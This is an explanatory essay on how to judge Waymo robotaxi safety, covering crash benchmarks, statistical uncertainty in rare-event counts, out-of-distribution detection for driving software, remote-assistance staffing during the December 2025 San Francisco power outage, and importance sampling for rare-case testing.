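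The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's record with the crash rate makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

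The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. This is the safer choice, because a car that brakes for no good reason can cause a rear-end crash without being legally to blame. It may still seem unfair to Waymo, since Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that in 48 of 78 of the company's more serious recent crashes, another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as one where a robotaxi made two other cars swerve into each other, because police records also omit vehicles that weren't touched.

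### Checks and objections from outside

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the crash reports that self-driving companies had to file with the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged from the remaining descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent met that standard. Of those that did, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car, over about 50 million miles of driving.

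By this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to the company's own figure. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

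Waymo's San Francisco results look worse here than in its own figures, probably in part because the institute compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars drove in its busiest parts. According to Waymo's release notes, California's police records also miss many crashes that only damage property. That would make human drivers look safer than they are, though the 71 per cent reduction in Los Angeles suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. The study is not fully independent, because it relied on Waymo's mileage and Waymo's descriptions of its crashes. The researchers also acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

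Some researchers remain unconvinced. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who co-wrote the "curse of rarity" paper, told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. He said this six months before the institute's study. Koopman objected more specifically that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody inside. If a robotaxi is empty half the time and has one passenger the other half, it carries 0.5 people on average. An ordinary taxi with the same passengers also has a driver, so it carries 1.5. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants even if the robotaxi drove no better.

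He is right about occupants, but they can't explain most of the result. Waymo's injury figures include people outside its cars, and crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 per cent. Airbags also deploy in an empty Waymo car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

### Three serious crashes instead of 38

In its figures for December 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 170.7 million miles, a reduction of 92.11 per cent. That works out at 3 crashes against 38. Three crashes are few enough that luck could have changed the percentage considerably.

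If serious crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number $K$ follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With a mean of $\lambda$,

$$\Pr(K=k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

An exact 95 per cent interval contains every mean that is reasonably compatible with a count of 3. Its upper end is the $\lambda$ at which 3 or fewer crashes would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

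$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda^3}{6}\right)=0.025,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\approx 8.77 .$$

The lower end is 0.62, at which 3 or more crashes would have the same small probability. Dividing both ends by 38 puts Waymo's rate between 1.6 and 23 per cent of the human rate, a reduction of 77 to 98 per cent.

The figure of 92 per cent is therefore too precise, but the cars clearly had fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. If 38 crashes were expected, the chance of 3 or fewer would be about 1 in 3 trillion. An error in the benchmark is a more realistic worry than luck, because the interval treats the 38 as exact. But the benchmark would have to be more than four times too high for the human rate to fall inside the interval, and none of its known problems looks nearly that large.

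By June 2026 the benchmark had grown to 58 crashes while Waymo's count was still 3, which narrows the interval to 85 to 99 per cent. The additional 100 million miles without a serious crash could be chance, because at the earlier rate Waymo would have expected fewer than two such crashes and would have had none about one time in six. The count of 3 may also rise, since Waymo classes an injury as serious only once it has a police report, and marks the case "unknown" until then.

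### Deaths

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the 2013 rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover that distance.

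Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in the first 127 million, and Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to him that this is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers as a whole cover about 80 million miles per death.

Raifman's comparison has the same mismatch as comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. One of the two deaths was in a seven-car crash in San Francisco. The national death rate counts that death once, but it would go on the record of all seven vehicles. Even if the comparison is taken at face value, the difference could easily be luck. Average drivers would have had 1.6 deaths over that distance, which is within the exact interval for a count of two (0.24 to 7.2).

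Waymo still doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so no more than three of its crashes on surface streets in the five areas can have been fatal by June 2026, leaving aside cases without a police report. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles with no deaths. That would rise to about 580 million if two crashes had killed one person each, and to about 710 million if three had. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take 2 billion miles.

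*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock judge a car by its mileage as if nothing else were known about it, when developers have good reasons for some confidence before the first driverless mile. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid fatal mistakes people make. But a human driver started every crash in the set, so the test could not reveal a fatal mistake that only the software would make.

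The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. But Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, which would make a given crash more deadly.

### A car that fails at every school bus

Suppose a fleet has Waymo's record up to June 2026, with one change. Its cars meet a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles and illegally pass it every time. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's real cars usually stop. Over 271.3 million miles, the imaginary fleet passes about 271,000 buses. How much this affects its record depends on how often a pass injures a child, so the table tries two invented rates and counts every such injury as serious:

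| | Always stops | Always passes, injury in 1 of 100,000 | Always passes, injury in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal passes | 0 | 271,000 | 271,000 |
| Serious crashes | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Reduction against humans | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Crashes with any injury | 183 | 186 | 210 |
| Reduction against humans | 82% | 82% | 79% |

In the middle column, the cars fail at every bus and still have 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Nobody could find the defect from the total, because a fleet that averages six serious crashes has three or fewer about one time in six. In the last column, the defect makes the serious-injury record much worse, so an average can expose a failure that does enough harm. Even there, the reduction in all injury crashes drops by only three percentage points.

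Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle many of the challenging situations people face in a lifetime of driving. This is correct for common dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because frequent failures would noticeably raise the crash rate. The argument doesn't work for situations that are rare or seldom end in a crash.

### Which miles count as similar

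A parent may want to know how safe a Waymo car will be on a wet morning outside a particular school. That trip can be classed with all Waymo miles, wet miles, miles in that city or miles near a stopped bus, and each class has its own failure rate. This is the reference class problem, in which the probability of a single event seems to depend on which class we put it in. A narrower class resembles the trip more closely but contains less data. The class of all Waymo miles has the most data but is probably the least relevant to the parent.

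The human benchmark raises the same problem. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including drunk drivers and those in old cars, because it wants to measure the effect on current traffic. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend's new car needs a different benchmark. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared 25 million miles of Waymo driving with both all drivers and drivers of recent models. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all drivers and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

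Professional drivers are a harder benchmark than average drivers. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans argued in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* that robotaxis will mostly replace taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, whom they described as 14 times safer than the average New York driver. They found that Waymo's rate of crashes involving a serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire cars.

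*Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the researchers have since retracted this safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The finding was already fragile because it relied on only three Waymo crashes, all in other cities, and the exact Poisson interval for the ratio of 1.5 ran from 0.3 to 4.4. Miller (2026) rejected it in his transport newsletter. Professional drivers are still the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace them. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging but still asks for that comparison. Waymo says that no public data allow it across a wide range of outcomes.

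### Freeways, new cities and snow

Both Waymo and the insurance institute left freeways out of their comparisons, so the 95 per cent figure does not cover the roads from which California barred the cars in November 2026. Liu told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Mistakes at higher speeds tend to have worse outcomes. Of the crashes Teoh and colleagues examined on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, 18 per cent were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 44 per cent of those on roads with limits above 45 mph.

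The evidence is better for new cities. In Atlanta, the latest city added to Waymo's comparison, the company's cars had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 56. Much of the benefit evidently carried over to streets and drivers the cars had less experience with. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said in a comment that Waymo (2026) published that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. Waymo also lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but this is very weak evidence because human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

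The percentage reduction in injury crashes in a new city will depend on its human drivers as well as on the cars. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The reductions are 90 and 65 per cent, mostly because the human benchmark rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. In a city with safer human drivers, an equally good robotaxi would show a smaller percentage reduction.

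The record is harder to extrapolate to different weather. According to Waymo, none of the five areas gets appreciable snow, so neither side of the comparison includes it. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it was preparing to drive without human specialists in Denver, where snow is routine, and its summer miles in Phoenix provide almost no evidence about braking on ice.

### New software and Simpson's paradox

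Waymo's total also combines miles driven on many software releases. The company says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions, that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety system, and that it reviews every release before use. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight.

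Resetting the safety record after a software update would delay evidence about common outcomes less than Waymo's reply suggests. Over 4 million miles, roughly a week of driving for the fleet, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo fewer than 3. If the whole fleet received an update at once, a week or two would show whether it still had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. For serious crashes, about 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks, would rule out the human rate at 95 per cent confidence. But a few weeks of driving would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles a rare type of scenario.

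Comparing releases by their averages can even give the wrong answer. In the following invented example, the company moves much of its driving from downtown streets to suburbs when it introduces a new release:

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 80 crashes in 80 million miles (1.0 per million) | 24 crashes in 20 million miles (1.2 per million) |
| Suburbs | 6 crashes in 20 million miles (0.3 per million) | 32 crashes in 80 million miles (0.4 per million) |
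| All driving | 86 crashes in 100 million miles (0.86 per million) | 56 crashes in 100 million miles (0.56 per million) |

The new release has a higher crash rate than the old one both downtown and in the suburbs, yet its overall rate is 35 per cent lower. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because the new release did most of its driving where crashes are rare. Waymo's location adjustment prevents this error in its comparison with human drivers, because it matches the human benchmark to where the cars drive. It does not correct for shifts in weather or time of day.

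### Pedestrians and children

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against a benchmark of 93. That is a reduction of more than 90 per cent for pedestrians as a whole, but it doesn't show that the reduction is as large for children. Drawing conclusions about individuals or a subgroup from figures for a whole group is called the ecological fallacy.

Suppose that children made up 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the benchmark, again an invented figure. Human drivers would then have injured a child in about 5 of the 93 crashes. A robotaxi that was no better than a human around children, and almost perfect around adults, could have 5 crashes with children and 2 with adults, for the same total of 7. Waymo's summary doesn't divide pedestrians by age, and 7 crashes would be too few for firm conclusions even if it did. The same applies to wheelchair users and road workers.

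On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Neither this crash nor the pedestrian total shows how safe the cars are around children. Calculating a useful rate would require knowing how often the cars passed children near a road and how those encounters ended.

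### Judging a whole fleet

A city deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm on its streets should still look at the average. Each kind of failure contributes to $F=\sum_i p_i f_i$ in proportion to how often it happens, as it should when the aim is fewer injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes. A city should not give up a benefit of that size because the cars behave strangely in situations that cause few injuries.

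Human drivers fail in systematic ways too, and a software update can't correct these failures. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent, though these factors don't always cause the crash. People also pass stopped school buses. But people and autonomous vehicles fail in different situations. Liu estimates that around 95 per cent of the situations in which autonomous vehicles crash or disengage are routine for people. Robotaxis can therefore prevent many ordinary crashes and still cause a few that almost no sober person would.

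A lower rate per mile might also not reduce total harm if robotaxis led to much more driving, as Koopman and Open Plans both fear. Waymo answers that its service would have to increase overall mileage by more than 80 per cent to cancel the benefit, but this understates the increase needed. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. Nobody can yet calculate the equivalent figure for deaths.

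A fleet's average safety record is a poor guide to whether a company should repair a known defect, because the company is choosing between the same fleet with the defect and without it. A 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes does not justify tolerating cars that pass stopped school buses if the company can repair the cars or keep them away from the buses at a modest cost.

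## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and asking for help

A company that knows school buses are a problem can keep its cars away from them. For a hazard that nobody has listed, the car's software would have to detect that its input is unlike the training data, and then slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Researchers can measure how unfamiliar an input is in several ways, but all of them miss important cases.

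### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

The simplest measure is the network's own confidence. A network that sorts images into categories computes a score $z_k$ for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The detector raises an alarm when the largest $p_k$ is low. But the probabilities always add up to 1 over the known categories, so they only show how well each label fits compared with the others, and the largest can be high even when no label fits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. They tested 14 image networks on general photographs, not street scenes, with the alarm set so that 95 per cent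 of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images passed too.

Engineers can also train several models on the same data and measure how much their outputs vary. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such detectors, explains that the models tend to disagree more where training examples are sparse. But disagreement won't reveal a shortcut that all the models share, such as looking for cones instead of a blocked lane. More data can also weaken the signal. In a small experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that as familiar data accumulated, the range of plausible models narrowed and detection of unfamiliar images got worse.

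A third option is to measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Features are the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an image. Schmidt and colleagues used the distance to the 50th-nearest training image and set the alarm to catch 95 per cent of changed street scenes. The false alarm rate on ordinary scenes was 0.2 per cent when the changed scenes came from a bad-weather dataset, 0.9 per cent when they came from India, 5 per cent for artificial rain and 62 per cent for artificial fog. They think different cameras explain part of the difference between these rates, so the detector may sometimes be reacting to an unfamiliar camera instead of unfamiliar weather.

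Averaging the network's uncertainty over all the pixels did far worse, with false alarm rates of 90 to 100 per cent. One network was usually less uncertain about Indian streets than about familiar ones, so its AUROC on Indian roads was only 9.5, while random guessing would score 50.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input $x$ into a shorter code and then rebuilds it as $\hat x$. The detector computes

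$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2$$

and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show how this can fail with a dataset of points whose two coordinates are always equal. An autoencoder can store one number and copy it twice. Even if no training point went beyond (10, 10), it may rebuild (1000, 1000) perfectly, because that point follows the same pattern.

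Reconstruction error can still give useful warnings. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applied it to driving models and found signs of trouble up to six seconds before a failure. But on tracks with changes too mild to cause a failure, the false alarm rate was 10 per cent when the target was 5, and 5 per cent when the target was 1.

### Why a network can be confident far from its data

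Many networks use a simple switching function called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces. If we multiply an input by a growing factor $t$, it eventually stays within one piece, where each score has the form $z_k=a_kt+b_k$. With two categories, the probability of the first is then

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(a_1-a_2)t+(b_1-b_2)]}} .$$

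If $a_1-a_2$ is 0.1 and the $b$ terms are equal, $p_1$ is 73 per cent at $t=10$ and 99.995 per cent at $t=100$. The network's confidence in the first category grows because the input is further away, even though there is no new evidence for that category. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this happens in almost all directions.

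*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixels have a maximum brightness, so a camera image can only be so far from the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a network will be confident about any particular street scene. A more general reason for overconfidence is that ordinary training penalises errors on the training examples but doesn't penalise confidence on other inputs. A policy trained to match recorded paths may not output a probability at all, and it produces a path for any image, even random noise.

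One remedy is to add a category for "anything else". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network with a suitably designed extra category will assign inputs to it when they are far enough from the training data. For inputs closer to the training data, the result depends on which examples were used to train the extra category. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra category but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

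### Familiar objects in the wrong place

A stop sign printed on a billboard is harder to flag than an elephant on the road. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced simulated tests with such billboards and with trucks carrying traffic lights, and Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, used them to compare three detectors. One measures the distance between small patches of the image and patches from ordinary drives. Another does the same for whole objects. The third asks GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024. The figures are percentages of frames flagged:

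| Detector | Strange objects | Traffic lights on a truck | Stop sign on a billboard | Ordinary frames (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch distance | 57 | 37 | 4 | 36 |
| Object distance | 37 | 54 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 30 | 12 | 3 |

The ordinary drives included billboards and stop signs, so nearly every patch of the billboard closely matched something in them. In one of the truck scenes, the patch detector flagged a Tesla Cybertruck, a model absent from the ordinary drives, but missed the combination of truck and traffic lights. Measuring distance for whole objects helped, but still missed five in six billboard frames.

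In *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026) prove a limit on detectors that merge an object and its surroundings into a single representation. A normal scene and an anomalous one can end up with the same representation, and then no rule based on that representation can classify both correctly. The researchers propose representing the object and its context separately and testing whether the two fit together. For Koopman's construction worker, such a test would have to compare the stop sign with the hand holding its pole.

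### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong decisions

A detector can measure novelty correctly and still be useless as a warning, because a policy may drive well in an odd scene and badly in an ordinary one. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD, an end-to-end research planner. They counted a frame as a failure if VAD's planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the expert's, or hit a road user that the expert's path avoided. VAD failed in 31 per cent of 5,119 recorded frames. The novelty of its camera features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 50, and the novelty of its bird's-eye view of the scene with 53, where guessing would score 50.

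A monitor trained on labelled failures did much better, reaching an AUROC of 90 using only the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path. But some of its skill came from recognising turns, where errors are common. When Advani and colleagues looked only at sharply curved drives, no monitor could predict errors in the car's final heading much better than chance. Predicting whether the plan would pass within a metre of another road user was also harder, with an AUROC of about 70. The test was open-loop. This kind of monitor also needs examples of failures, which are scarcest for the rarest situations.

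Another approach checks predictions against what happens next. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) tracks the error of the software's motion forecasts over time, since an image that looks normal can still lead to a bad forecast. This might suit a case like the badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix, but the errors need time to show before the car arrives.

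*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's action rather than the scene. A vision-language model is given up to 2.5 seconds of video and selects whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this answer with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 77 per cent of wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12 per cent of correct ones. A simpler monitor that assessed the whole video in one step caught 54 per cent, with 7 per cent false alarms.

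In a variant of the test, the monitor caught 93 per cent of needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard. It caught only 48 per cent of failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. These failures are usually more dangerous than needless reactions. The monitor took a median of 47 seconds per clip, so in its present form it can be used to search logs but is too slow to give warnings in a moving car.

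### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Suppose one scene in a million is both dangerous and unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these scenes with a false alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent. Write $p$ for the share of dangerous scenes, $r$ for the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ for the false alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.00000099}{0.00000099+0.000999999}\approx 0.001 .$$

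A million scenes produce about one correct alarm and a thousand false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. At the rates Adejumo and colleagues measured, only about one alarm in 155,000 would be correct.

Whether this matters depends on what the car does after an alarm. A fleet of 3,000 cars that meets ten scenes per mile and drives 4 million miles a week would have about 40,000 false alarms a week, or 13 per car. Slowing down slightly 13 times a week would do little harm, but stopping in traffic that often would be hazardous. If all the alarms went to remote agents, with 70 on duty at all times, each would get between three and four an hour. They could handle that number, but an agent who answers "carry on" a thousand times for every real danger may stop looking carefully.

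A second detector can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first, made independent errors, and examined only the scenes the first had flagged, about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, two detectors trained on the same driving data may make the same mistakes. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, first removing the obviously harmless cases and then training on the harder ones. They report good results, but on a simulated moon lander and a walking robot, not on cars.

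### What remote assistance needs

Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to work. The car has to detect when it needs help, the remote agent has to understand the scene, there has to be time and the means to resolve the problem, and the agent's decision has to be right. If each condition held in 95 per cent of difficult situations, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 81 per cent.

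All the methods above try to detect when a car needs help. *Shifts* (2021), a dataset for testing driving models under changed conditions, suggests that a car could ask a remote operator for help whenever its uncertainty is high. This plan fails when the car is wrong but confident, because it then has no reason to ask.

An agent who joins when the question arrives may also not know what happened earlier. Koopman's examples are a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back, and a person on the ground who may have been hit or may only have tripped. The live picture can look the same whether the person was hit or tripped, so the agent may need to replay what happened, which could take tens of seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph covers almost 270 metres in 20 seconds, so remote help is of little use against an imminent collision. It mainly suits cars that have already stopped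 or can safely stop.

Some companies let the vehicle reject bad advice. The trucking company Aurora wrote, in a reply published by the Office of Senator Markey, that its system acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. This would stop an agent from sending a truck into a visible obstacle. It offers less protection when the agent supplies a fact the software could not determine, as in Austin, where an agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading.

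In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Ed Markey asked Waymo how often its cars request help. The Verge reported that the company declined to give a rate per mile and called the number "not material", though it would help show how close the 70 agents are to their limit. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance.

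### The San Francisco power cut

A car that cannot get an answer in time needs a fallback, which is usually to stop. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. Even stopping has to be designed or learned, and in simulation several policies kept driving towards a fully blocked road. Stopping at the kerb is usually harmless, but another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a freeway lane, and a car stopped in a junction may block an ambulance.

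On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars coped at first but ran into trouble as the outage continued into the evening. Requests then arrived faster than agents could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

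Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Meanwhile, the backlog had also affected the telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco told the state regulator of three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. A Waymo representative quoted in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) said stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

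Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The lack of agents does seem to be a management failure, but the rule for when a car requests help is part of the system's design, and Waymo changed it. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It began sending the fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency planning and more training for first responders.

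### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

As a rough model, suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. The request frequency and duration are invented. The cars would then make 25 requests a minute, which would keep 25 agents busy on average. If the cars ask independently, the number of busy agents would typically vary by about 5 either way, so Waymo's 70 agents would practically never all be busy.

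Independence matters a great deal here. If each of $n$ cars needs an agent with probability $p$ at a given moment, and the needs of any two cars have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$np(1-p)\,[\,1+(n-1)\rho\,].$$

With $\rho=0$, the standard deviation is 5. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 28, and 70 agents are then less than two standard deviations above the average. The average stays at 25, so a company that planned from average demand would have no warning.

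Now suppose the power fails in an area where 1,000 of the cars are driving, and each of them asks for help at a junction after every five minutes of driving. The other 2,000 cars still need about 17 agents, which leaves 53 to answer 53 requests a minute. Each of the 1,000 cars therefore gets an answer about every 19 minutes, driving for five of them and standing still for the other 14. At any moment, nearly three quarters of the cars in the area are stopped in the road. Answering every request immediately would take about 184 agents in total, more than seven times the average need.

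The model doesn't account for the fact that stopped cars can block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. He doubts that remote assistance can clear such a jam if it treats every car as independent, because an answer from a remote assistant doesn't help a car that can't move until the one in front does.

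Koopman wants companies to plan for extra staff to handle surges in requests for help, including during hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced. The cheaper solution is to answer a question once for all the cars it affects, which is roughly what Waymo's outage update does. That works when the company has foreseen the question and the same answer is right at every junction. But a police officer may be directing traffic at one junction with failed traffic lights and not at the next, and a car that requests help less often has to detect the officer by itself.

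## Training and testing on concentrated rare cases

A car has few good options once it meets a hazard that its training hardly covered, so developers try to supply the missing experience beforehand. They simulate rare situations, search old recordings for them, generate them, or train an adversarial agent to create them. All of these methods make rare cases a far larger share of the data than they are in ordinary driving, where they are so scarce that they have almost no effect on training.

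### Simulating danger more often and correcting for it

Suppose engineers want to know how often a policy crashes in simulated highway traffic. The car ahead brakes very hard in one run in 10,000, the policy crashes in a tenth of those runs, and it never crashes otherwise. The crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. Measuring that rate to within 10 per cent requires observing about 100 crashes, which takes about ten million runs.

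Importance sampling reaches the same precision with far fewer. The engineers draw runs $x_i$ from an altered distribution $Q$ in which danger is common. They then weight each run by its probability in normal traffic, $P$, divided by its probability under $Q$:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{crash in run } x_i].$$

If the car ahead brakes hard in half of the altered runs, each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 include hard braking and about 100 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is $100\times0.0002/2000$, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Its relative standard error is about 10 per cent, the same as for ten million ordinary runs.

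The weights are accurate only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. If real drivers brake that hard once in 2,000 runs, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and the small standard error does not reflect this error. Concentrating on one danger can also cause the test to miss another. If the policy also crashed in one in a million ordinary runs, the 1,000 ordinary runs in the sample would almost certainly include no such crash, and the estimate would usually be about 9 per cent too low.

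In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to complete driving systems, including one that drove from simulated camera images. The system being tested drove one of six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of a simulated California highway, and the other five imitated human drivers from traffic recordings. An algorithm repeatedly ran the simulation and shifted $Q$ towards the most dangerous runs. Under the final $Q$, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster.

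The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. The gain was much smaller than in the hard-braking example because about 500 quantities varied at once and the researchers limited how far $Q$ could move, partly to keep the other drivers realistic.

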